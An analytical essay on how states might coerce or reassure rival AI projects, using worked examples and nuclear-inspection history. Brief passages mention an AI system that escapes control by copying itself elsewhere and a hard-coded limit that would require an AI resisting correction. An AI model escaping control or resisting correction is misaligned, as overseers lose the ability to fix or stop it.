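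Lastly, the coercer may decide to attack because of what the concession reveals. Suppose a laboratory opens its records to a rival to prove that people direct its research, and the records also show that its systems are a year ahead of what the rival's spies had reported. The rival asked for the records because it feared an accident, but the laboratory's progress now gives it a different reason to attack.

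Pauly proposes a remedy for each of the last three problems and tests these remedies mainly on nuclear disputes. A coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting a demand ends the punishment attached to it. It can show that it controls any partner that might spoil the deal. And it can tell the target what the coercer already knows, so that the target gives nothing away by admitting it. This last remedy suits past violations better than AI capabilities, because a state can list the violations it has discovered but can't promise not to react with alarm to an AI lead it hasn't yet discovered.

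A target doesn't have to fully trust the promise that it won't be attacked if it complies. Pauly describes giving in as a gamble, and a target will accept a larger chance of betrayal if the punishment for defiance is severe enough. He also expects such promises to be more believable between equals, since each side can punish the other for cheating. American and Chinese projects may be able to punish each other in this way for some time. That balance would weaken as one of them approached superintelligence, which is also when its owner would most need to trust the other side's promise.

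### Why safe conduct calms only one fear

Pauly distinguishes the promise "comply and I won't punish you" from the more general promise "I mean you no harm," and his theory covers only the first. The two are hard to separate for AI, because a state that promises to spare careful projects will want to keep that promise only if it would tolerate a careful project's success.

A project that complies may still expect to be attacked, because Hendrycks and colleagues count even a rival's well-controlled AI as a threat to survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, says that states would have rational grounds for espionage and military intervention if superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage.

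An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a conduct-based threat. Suppose the rival would lose 100 from an accident and 40 from attacking the project, including the risk of retaliation. An attack always works. A careless project has a 30 percent chance of causing an accident, a careful one has a 10 percent chance, and either succeeds if there is no accident. The rival attacks whenever it expects to lose more than 40 by waiting.

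If the project's success would cost the rival 60, its expected loss from the careless project is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. Its expected loss from the careful one is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. It attacks both. If success would cost it only 20, the losses are 44 and 28, and it spares the careful project. The table adds other values:

| Cost to the rival if the project succeeds | Expected loss from careless project | Expected loss from careful project | What the rival attacks |
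|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 19 | Neither |
| 20 | 44 | 28 | Only the careless project |
| 30 | 51 | 37 | Only the careless project |
| 40 | 58 | 46 | Both |
| 60 | 72 | 64 | Both |
| 120 | 114 | 118 | Both |

The threat encourages care only if the rival rates the harm it would suffer from the project's success between about 14 and 33. Below that range, the rival isn't worried enough to attack at all. Above it, the rival would attack even a careful project, and an owner who knows this will treat the announced threat against unsafe conduct as a threat against progress. In the last row, where domination is worse for the rival than an accident, a careful project alarms the rival more than a careless one because careful work is more likely to succeed.

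In the same example, greater power makes a rival's promise to spare a careful project less credible. Suppose the rival loses 20 if a project succeeds, so it would spare the careful project. If better saboteurs then reduce its loss from attacking from 40 to 20, it would attack the careful project, because it would expect to lose 28 by leaving the project alone.

Increasing the rival's loss from attacking has the opposite effect. If the rival loses 60 from a project's success and 68 from attacking, it attacks the careless project but not the careful one. This works only if the loss from attacking is between 64 and 72, which is a narrow range to hit on purpose. When the loss from a project's success is 20, the range is 28 to 44, which is twice as wide.

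How much governments fear a rival's success is a matter of judgment. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out an attack that delayed American AI by at least six months. His main reason is that China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty. That distrust doesn't depend on an American laboratory's safety record, because it stems from Washington's past attempts to overthrow some governments that challenged its core interests.

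Like Tan's model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds conditions in which two states race even though catastrophe is probable, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe.

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues for a lower figure in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He doubts that AI will let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never rehearse the strike realistically and the defender could use decoys or keep moving its weapons. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could survive a rival's success. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that what leaders believe may matter more than the reality. A government that wrongly thinks its missiles are about to become useless has the same motive to attack as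 one that is right.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds some hope in that uncertainty. It calls the worst case "trampling", in which the United States uses powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. If the rival would lose 120 from being trampled and sees a 50% chance of that if the project succeeds, its expected loss from the project's success is 60, and it attacks both projects. If reassurance lowered the chance to 25%, the expected loss would fall to 30, and the rival would spare the careful project while still distrusting the project's owner a good deal.

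### Making the threatener's promise believable

When the rival would lose 60 from the careful project's success and 40 from an attack, it gains 24 by attacking. It will keep a promise to spare that project only if it would lose more than 24 by breaking the promise, or if something makes the project's success less frightening. Equal limits, outside judges and relief in stages mostly help by increasing what the rival would lose by breaking its promise.

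A state that demands human-directed research from its rival could accept the same limit on its own laboratories. This would lower the risk of accidents on both sides. It would also counter the suspicion that the demand is a trick to win the race, because the threatening state could not sabotage a compliant project and then race ahead without openly breaking its own limit. *The Manhattan Trap* describes states that prefer mutual restraint and race only because they expect others to. Equal limits that both sides can check could change that expectation.

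Equal limits do less to reduce the fear of domination. If the United States is a year ahead when both countries accept the limits, it may still be a year ahead when it reaches superintelligence. To reduce that fear, the two countries would have to limit the lead itself, and the leading country would have to give up more.

A third party could judge whether a project had complied, so that the threatening state did not make that decision itself. An attack on a project that a respected judge had just cleared would be harder to excuse, and the judge could settle honest disputes about the risk of accidents. But a certificate that a project has its AI firmly under control would not reassure a state that fears what the owner will do with that AI.

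Third parties can also give way to pressure. In 2023, Qatar held $6 billion of Iran's money under a deal in which Iran released five American detainees. After the detainees were freed, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again. An outside judge of AI projects would need to be independent enough to tell a great power it was wrong, and a great power might not agree to such a judge.

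A rival state that is already applying pressure, for example by withholding chips, is well placed to offer relief in stages. It could release a tenth of the chips after each of ten steps, so that if it broke its promise, the project's owner would lose at most the concessions made in one step. Each completed step would add to the kind of record that Schelling thought a compellent promise needed. Staging mainly reduces the owner's fear of being cheated, though it would also give the rival time to see whether the safety measures worked.

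A rival that has only threatened sabotage has nothing to ease in return for compliance, unless it has already started low-level sabotage. A rival's record of keeping promises may also be misleading. The rival might keep ten small promises while the project is years from completion, then break the eleventh when superintelligence is a month away, because by then it has far more at stake.

### Making the owner's success less frightening

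The project's owner has to make the other promises, which Patell and Guest say are difficult for two reasons. The power shift problem is that a promise has to hold after its maker has become much stronger, when penalties that seem large today may look trivial. The type shift problem is that the maker may change, either because new officials take over or because the same officials discover that they like dominance once they have it.

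These problems make many ordinary signs of goodwill unconvincing. An aggressive state would spend a fortune on gestures of peace as readily as a peaceful one, since it has even more to gain from reaching dominance without being attacked first. A public pledge puts a leader's reputation at stake, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to. Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force and covert action, but this would probably be only a small obstacle to a president who wanted to exploit a sudden advantage.

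**Shared benefits.** The owner could promise its rival a share of the wealth, medicines or technology that its AI produces, which would give the rival less reason to fear domination. If the owner's success then harmed the rival by 30 instead of 60, the rival would again spare the careful project. But the owner would hand over most of the share after it had become dominant, when nobody could force it to keep its promise. Giving the rival a copy of the AI system immediately would be more convincing, but then either country might lose control of it.

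**Resources in escrow.** Patell and Guest consider handing valuable assets to a third party, which would return them only if the owner behaved. In their most practical version, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This addresses the risk of domination, and no one has to decide when to return the chips, because they could stay abroad indefinitely while the United States kept using them. But the chips might be worth too little to restrain a country that powerful AI had made far richer, and a country strong enough to overpower its rival might be able to take them back by force.

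A more ambitious arrangement would be joint off-switches, which would let each state shut down the other's largest data centers. This is the only device here that directly addresses both fears. The switches could stop a system that its owner had lost control of, unless the system had already copied itself elsewhere. They could also stop an owner who was about to dominate, as long as that owner still depended on those data centers.

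A switch is dangerous because it lets a state attack with little loss to itself. If the rival lost only 5 by pressing the switch, it would stop both careful and careless projects in every row of the table. The two states could design the switch to shut down both countries' data centers at once, so that neither could use it to get ahead. But a state that was losing the race might still press it, since it would lose less than its rival. Both states would also have to protect the switch against hackers.

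Delaney suggests that the United States could use its model specifications, the documents that define how a developer wants its AI to behave, to forbid the AI from helping it overthrow foreign governments. The specifications would also require the AI to block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. He doubts that this would be enough. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before achieving dominance that would bind it afterwards, when normal international pressure no longer works. He also thinks it may be reluctant to restrict itself this much.

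According to Patell and Guest, developers would need AI systems that reliably refuse forbidden requests, which nobody yet knows how to build. Anyone with full access to a system can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The rival would have to verify that every system it knew about had this limit and that no other systems existed. Even then, a system that refused to design weapons might make a scientific discovery that people could turn into a weapon without its help.

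Limits of this kind address only the fear of domination, and they could make accidents more likely. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but a limit that survives every attempt to remove it, across generations of systems, would require an AI that resists correction. If the developers made a mistake in writing the limit, they might not be able to fix it.

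Such limits may have support at home. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that even a well-controlled superintelligence could upset the balance of power inside the country that builds it. A legislature that feared the executive might want an AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. Foreign governments could find a limit more believable if the owner's citizens had reasons to defend it.

### Assurance without threats

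Some strategists would rather drop the threat. Mazarr proposes what he calls a mirror image of MAIM, in which the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States could adopt this as official doctrine and show restraint in using its new AI capabilities, so that others have less reason to fear subjugation. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

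Mazarr's strategy therefore centers on resilience. The United States would disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, harden and defend the rest, and keep the ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. It would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. His model is the Cold War, which he thinks stayed peaceful because neither superpower could strike first and escape the consequences. He objects that MAIM does the opposite by making the first strike routine.

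Mueller's chapter in the 2025 volume describes three ways for a state to avoid attacks on its AI projects. It can defend them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward the potential attacker. The last approach is meant to make leaving a project alone more attractive than attacking it, and Kreps and colleagues give transparency and agreements to share technology as examples.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes a strategy that relies more on defense. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever course the AI race takes and to keep the country's options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

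In terms of the worked example, resilience raises the cost of an attack to the attacking state, and countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons lower the cost to that state of a rival's success. Both make the state less likely to attack a careful project. A little resilience could even help a conduct-based threat, by making attacks too costly to use against any but the most dangerous projects, but a lot of it would protect careless projects too. If a rival's success would cost the state 60, the state would not attack any project once an attack cost it more than 72.

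That would remove the pressure to finish before saboteurs arrive, but it would not give anyone a new reason to be careful. In the earlier example of a fast and a careful route, a government with no close competitor preferred the careful route when nobody threatened it, so ending the threat might be enough to make such a government choose it. A government in a close race would still be tempted to cut corners, and the AGI Rideout strategy, which sets no limit on the pace of development, would not discourage that.

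Hendrycks and Khoja would say that these proposals assume too much. They think states will prepare sabotage anyway, and that voluntary limits need something to enforce them. A state that pledges not to attack still has the cyber unit that would carry out the attack, and its government would probably break the pledge if it came to fear for its survival.

This is a strong objection to relying on pledges alone, which Mazarr doesn't do, but a weaker one to offering them. Patell and Guest point out that when Hendrycks and Khoja say states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, they don't consider whether the rival could deliberately earn some trust. If states will be able to sabotage projects whatever they promise, a careful project has even more need to be told when they wouldn't do so.

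A state could combine the two positions by pledging not to attack any project that met agreed standards, while making no such promise to the others. Its threat against careless projects would remain, and careful ones could cite the pledge if it attacked them. Before making the pledge, the state would have to decide whether it could let a careful rival finish first. If it could not, it would do better to negotiate over the rival's lead or over what the rival could do with its AI, because the rival's safety measures would not be its real concern.

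## Inspection as a way out, and the record of nuclear inspections under threat

A promise to spare careful projects is worth little to a project that can't show it is careful. Inspection could let it do so, and would give the project's owner a way out of the threat if three things were true:

- The owner can afford to admit inspectors. If it would lose its lead by doing so, it may prefer to risk an attack.
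- The threatening state can confirm that the project has complied, and believes what the inspectors tell it.
- The danger of attack then falls by enough to repay the owner for what it has revealed.

States have often demanded access to nuclear programs under threat of sanctions or bombing. No one has yet tried this with AI, so the nuclear cases are the best evidence on whether inspection works as a way out.

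### What the inspected side gives away

An inspector who stays long enough to confirm that people direct a laboratory's research will also learn what they are researching. Much of an AI company's lead may consist of ideas that a visitor can remember, and its finished system is a set of files that a thief can copy. By contrast, a spy who memorized the design of a uranium plant would still need years to build one. Inspectors could also learn military secrets, because a country's armed forces may use the same AI system, on the same chips, as the company's commercial customers.

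Inspection also reveals information that a potential attacker could use to decide where to strike. To confirm that a data center holds no undeclared chips, inspectors need to know the building's layout, and they will probably see where the power and cooling equipment is and how the guards work.

Inspection protects a project from sabotage only if it reduces the number of attempts by a larger factor than it raises their chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of trying to sabotage a closed project, and that 30 percent of its attempts succeed. The project then has about a 70 percent chance of surviving 24 months. If it admits inspectors, the reassured rival has only a 2 percent chance of trying each month, but 60 percent of its attempts succeed because it now knows the site. The project's chance of surviving rises only to 75 percent.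 If the monthly chance of an attempt had fallen only to 3 percent, the project's chance of surviving would have been 65 percent, lower than without inspection.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state being monitored. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there will be no agreement, even if both sides would gain from one. They find this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three contests account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

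Vaynman and Tristan Volpe develop the idea in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which examines why states control some technologies and not others. They look at how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

| | Technology stands somewhat apart | Technology runs through the economy and the military |
|---|---|---|
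| **Uses are easy to tell apart** | Light checks are enough and reveal little | Light checks are enough, so a state can keep its other secrets |
| **Uses are hard to tell apart** | Checks must be intrusive but reveal little else | Checks must be intrusive and reveal a great deal |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" for arms control, and they place AI in it. A system that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, and checking which it is used for would require inspecting the businesses and military units that use it.

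Their argument is strongest against agreements that would ban military AI and permit civilian AI. A conduct-based threat requires a narrower check. An inspector can find out whether people direct the research without knowing how the results will be used, so it matters less that civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. But the inspector still has to watch the research from inside, which exposes the project's secrets. An owner could limit the damage by moving its most advanced research to a separate site with no military customers, though that would also give saboteurs a single place to attack.

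### South Africa

From 1975 the United States and others pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Signing would have opened all of its nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs for the United Nations. If South Africa complied, it was supposed to regain the reactor fuel that the United States had cut off and avoid further sanctions.

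In July 1977 two Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States the next month. The American ambassador showed photographs to South Africa's foreign minister, and South Africa called off its test and pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives. It then developed them in secret and eventually built six bombs.

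Pauly argues that a target will defy even a believable threat if it expects to suffer either way, and went through the South African government's records to find out why it had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South African leaders took the threats seriously and knew that sanctions hurt. But the countries making the threats were also punishing South Africa for apartheid, and its leaders concluded that signing the treaty would not end the punishment. Andre Buys, who later led work on the country's nuclear strategy, described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

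They were probably right about the sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to deal with the bomb separately from apartheid, but in 1986 Congress passed a law covering both over the president's veto. The five conditions that President George H. W. Bush later listed for lifting that law's sanctions all concerned apartheid and political reform. An AI project may face the same difficulty if its rival fears both an accident and domination.

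South Africa also had secrets to protect. In the 1980s it negotiated with the IAEA over inspections of a new enrichment plant, while an internal committee planned to drag out the talks as long as possible. Inspectors would have discovered how much of the plant's technology came from abroad, and foreign governments would then have cut off the supply.

President F. W. de Klerk ended the standoff after 1989 by giving way on both issues. Pauly doesn't count this as a triumph of coercion, because the government dismantled the bombs mainly to keep a Black-majority government from inheriting them. South Africa destroyed the weapons before admitting any inspectors. Officials had watched inspectors blow up Iraqi facilities and feared the same treatment if they confessed. South Africa signed the treaty in July 1991, and Bush lifted the sanctions two days later.

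South Africa's first declaration listed hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The inspectors concentrated on making sure that none was missing and did not ask what it had been for. De Klerk admitted only in 1993 that the country had built bombs. The inspectors' tact probably made cooperation easier, and an inspectorate for AI could likewise start by asking what a laboratory is doing now and leave its past violations for later. But even with a cooperative government, the checking was slow. Inspectors had to open and measure drums of nuclear waste one at a time, and the IAEA did not confirm until 2010 that all of the material was in peaceful use.

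### Iraq

On 7 June 1981, before Iraq faced any serious demand for disarmament, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq had signed the NPT and the reactor was subject to IAEA inspection, but this did not prevent the attack, because Israel feared what Iraq would eventually do with the reactor, not any particular breach of the rules.

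Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it did some of both. In her account, Iraq had no organized weapons program before the attack, only research that was drifting in that direction. The bombing led Saddam Hussein to start a secret program to enrich uranium, which was a slower and harder route than the reactor would have offered. Even so, by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the effort grew from about 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. His figures may be unreliable, since some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved false.

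The opposing argument is that Saddam already wanted a bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki, in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), use captured Iraqi records to show that before the attack he was already discussing how nuclear weapons would help him fight Israel. If he would have started a weapons program anyway, the bombing destroyed his reactor and delayed him by several years. He still had no bomb during the 1991 Gulf War. Skeptics reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt.

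Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the attack, but both sides agree that it closed off one route and that Iraq then worked harder and in secret on another. A sabotaged AI project could respond the same way, and would probably lose less time because its staff would still know how to rebuild their systems. Its new site would be harder for both saboteurs and inspectors to find.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and destroy its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs under inspection, and promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once it had done so. Iraq destroyed its programs, but it destroyed many weapons secretly and kept poor records, so it could not later prove they were gone. Pauly found that Iraq admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. New discoveries then made it seem that there was always more to find.

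Iraqi leaders also stopped believing that disarming would end the sanctions. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said publicly that she did not agree that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In recorded meetings, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

Saddam's fear of being spied on was also justified. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services, including those that protected him. A few weeks earlier, the inspectors had withdrawn and American and British forces had bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq then kept the inspectors out for four years.

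They returned in November 2002, after the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The chief inspector for chemical and biological weapons, Hans Blix, said he needed some more months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

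Of the four countries, Iraq is the clearest warning to an AI project that accepting inspection may not prevent an attack. Iraq was attacked even though it had let inspectors in and they were getting the main question right. Its cooperation was late and grudging, though, and Blix had complained about it to the Council in January. It is also unclear whether any response from Iraq would have prevented the war. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) mentions the argument that the Bush administration planned to invade whatever Iraq did, in which case the demand for compliance was never sincere.

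### Libya

The United States and Britain wanted Libya to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and let foreign experts check that it had. In return, Muammar Qaddafi would escape sanctions and, as he understood it, the threat of attack. He agreed in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq and days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein.

Pauly doubts that fear alone was enough to persuade Qaddafi, although the timing suggests it. During the negotiations Qaddafi suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and then attack, and the events in Iraq made him more suspicious. Each time the threat became more believable, he asked for stronger assurances. American and British officials kept people who might have spoiled the deal out of the talks. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from inside the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani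 engineer who had supplied Libya's equipment, so a confession would tell the Americans and British little that they did not already know.

Libya disarmed, and the deal held for more than seven years. In 2011 Qaddafi's forces moved to crush an uprising. NATO countries intervened with air strikes that helped the rebels overthrow him, and rebels killed him that October.

Pauly describes the intervention as reneging on the bargain. A defender of the intervention could reply that the bargain concerned weapons, and that Libya was attacked for what its government was doing to its own people. That distinction would have meant little to Qaddafi, and it meant little to North Korea, whose foreign ministry said during the bombing that the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. Keeping the program might not have saved Qaddafi, since Libyan engineers had struggled to make it work.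 But he permanently gave up a possible means of protection in exchange for a promise that did not cover later disputes.

An AI project that agreed to slow down or to keep its data center in an unprotected building would make a similar exchange. Its rival might comply fully with an agreement about AI and still attack the data center in a war over something else.

### Iran

Iran has bargained with several threatening states at once. In 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq, it scaled back its work on nuclear weapons although nobody had offered it much assurance, so a frightening enough threat can apparently make up for weak assurance. But Iran gave up only part of the program, and moved the rest underground or into research it could more easily deny.

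In the fuller bargain of 2015, Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on its uranium enrichment, and six powers agreed to lift the sanctions on its nuclear program. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book, Pauly credits the deal partly to the Obama administration's decision to separate the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. He also found that Iran negotiated only after the danger of an Israeli air strike had receded. If threats alone produced concessions, Iran should have been readiest to negotiate when that danger was greatest.

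For the next few years, inspection worked as a way out. Iran opened its sites to inspectors, the IAEA reported that it was keeping to the deal's main limits, and sanctions eased. Then President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent purity. The deal had allowed 3.67 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent.

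Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the war began, but inspectors were still working in the country. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran had just told the IAEA about a new enrichment site at Isfahan, and that inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began. The inspectors canceled the visit, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the site was or whether it contained nuclear material.

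Iran then closed the bombed sites to inspectors. By February 2026 it had let them into nearly all of the undamaged sites at least once, but in a letter that month it called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and threats against it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, advised American and Iranian negotiators on verification at talks in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says this war, too, has damaged nuclear facilities.

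By November 2026 the inspectors and the attackers were in a deadlock. The only place that the IAEA had inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. In September its board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The two sides explained the deadlock in opposite ways:

- The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out.
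- Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster.

Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war ended permanently and Iran's demands were met. Neither condition was close to being met. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, the day before Grossi addressed the board. Grossi asked for small technical steps that might build some confidence.

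Iran also worries about what inspection would reveal. It complained to the IAEA that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and insisted that inspectors' findings stay confidential. If Iran expects more air strikes, it has a reason not to tell anyone where it keeps its remaining uranium.

The attacks have not visibly sped up Iran's nuclear work. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But the attackers ended up knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium. Before June 2025 the IAEA could account for about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which Grossi said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors should check such material every month,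 but by November 2026 they had not seen it for nearly a year and a half. A state that bombed an AI project for refusing inspection could likewise end up knowing less about the project than before.

### How often coercion works

Pauly opens his book with the success rates that earlier researchers calculated. American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and threats by stronger states in general have worked 36 percent of the time.

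How often threats work depends on how success is defined. Sechser collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it did not. In his main figures, he counts a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily meets the substance of the demand in full. He counts it as a failure if the target meets only part of the demand, or if the threatening state goes on to take what it wanted by force, which he records separately.

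| Type of case | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target did | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener spent no more than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the threatener had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| Threatener had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

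Stronger states do worse, which fits the theory that a powerful state's promise of restraint is hard to believe, but there are other explanations. Targets that would give in easily to a great power may do so before it has to threaten them, so only the stubborn ones appear in the data. Sechser has also argued that a weak state resists a strong one to avoid looking like an easy victim the next time. He presents the figures as simple comparisons that don't account for other influences. The result for shows of force needs the same caution, because a state probably mobilizes its army for the demands it cares about most.

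Many threats against AI projects would not qualify for Sechser's dataset, which leaves out demands that a state only implies and demands that a target not begin something. It would exclude "Do not let your AI systems take over your research" if people were still in charge of the project. "Admit inspectors" would count if the state threatened military force, and Sechser gives the acceptance of weapons inspectors as an example of a policy demand.

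The nuclear cases look much better. Pauly counts 21 attempts to force states to limit their nuclear programs, of which 15, or 71 percent, won a concession. But he counts any concession as a success, even a temporary one. His successes include South Africa's 1977 pledges, although it went on to build six bombs, and its disarmament after 1989, which he attributes mostly to domestic politics. Counting both as failures would lower the rate to 62 percent.

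The successes also include American pressure on West Germany, South Korea and, twice, Taiwan, all of which depended on the United States for their defense. Three more involved Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet weapons. Without those seven cases, 8 of 14 attempts won some concession. That is still better than the usual rate, partly, Pauly thinks, because states have offered inventive assurances in nuclear disputes. For a threat against unsafe AI, though, a partial or temporary concession might be worth very little. The threat would count as a success by this measure even if the project stopped for a month and then resumed the dangerous work in secret.

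### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran were all much weaker than the states that threatened them. An American or Chinese AI project would belong to a nuclear power that could retaliate. This makes an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003 very unlikely, and Pauly expects promises between equals to be easier to believe. Being able to retaliate also makes a demand easier to refuse. Only about 8 percent of the pairings of threatener and target in Sechser's data involve two major powers, so the data provide little evidence about such cases.

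Countries of equal power can also inspect each other, an arrangement none of these four countries could ask for. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Each side stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant was still making a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one, so the Americans measured what came out, and X-rayed some of it, without entering the workshops. Both sides learned enough to detect a violation while keeping most of their secrets. AI has no equivalent yet, because a finished system can be sent out of a building over a cable, where inspectors at the gate would not see it.

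The four governments were also accused of seeking a weapon and told to give it up. A conduct-based threat would let an AI project keep its systems and go on improving them, which should make compliance more attractive than it was for Qaddafi. But states had already agreed on rules for nuclear programs. All four countries eventually joined the NPT, which obliged them to accept inspection, and the IAEA had trained staff and decades of experience. An AI inspectorate would start without any of this.

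Uranium is also easier to monitor than research. It is scarce and radioactive, and it leaves traces that sensitive equipment can find years later, which is why South African officials did not expect to hide theirs. An AI laboratory can delete its records of an unsupervised experiment in seconds. An AI project might also be finished in two years, far less than the 19 years the IAEA took to finish its work in South Africa.

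Private ownership raises a different problem. Governments ran the four nuclear programs, and the government that bore the burden of inspection also stood to gain from being left alone. A private AI laboratory would lose its trade secrets for the sake of its country's safety, and might expect compensation or resist. Governments can overcome this, at least where they care enough. Under the 1987 treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored an American factory that belonged to a private company, Hercules. But Hercules was a defense contractor whose main customer was the government. The leading AI companies sell to the whole world, and could lose customers as well as secrets if foreign inspectors were present.

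## Ambiguous red lines, covert sabotage and risks nobody controls

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants deliberately, and Iran knew who had attacked and roughly why. Sabotage of an AI project could be much less clear to both sides, because the saboteur may not know how far its operation will spread and the project may never learn that it was sabotaged.

### Threats that leave something to chance

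Schelling saw a use for this kind of uncertainty. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considered how a state could threaten a disaster that it would suffer too, such as nuclear war. Few would believe that the state would choose the disaster, but it could start a process that might end in one, such as a military confrontation in which a nervous officer might fire without orders. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance." Similarly, a man in a rowboat who wants his companion to row can rock the boat and risk capsizing it, even if a threat to drown them both wouldn't be credible.

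The Cuban missile crisis worked somewhat like this. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Neither government had chosen that step, and it showed them both how easily they could end up at war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could still reduce the danger by giving way. The next day he agreed to remove the missiles in return for American promises, and the blockade ended in November.

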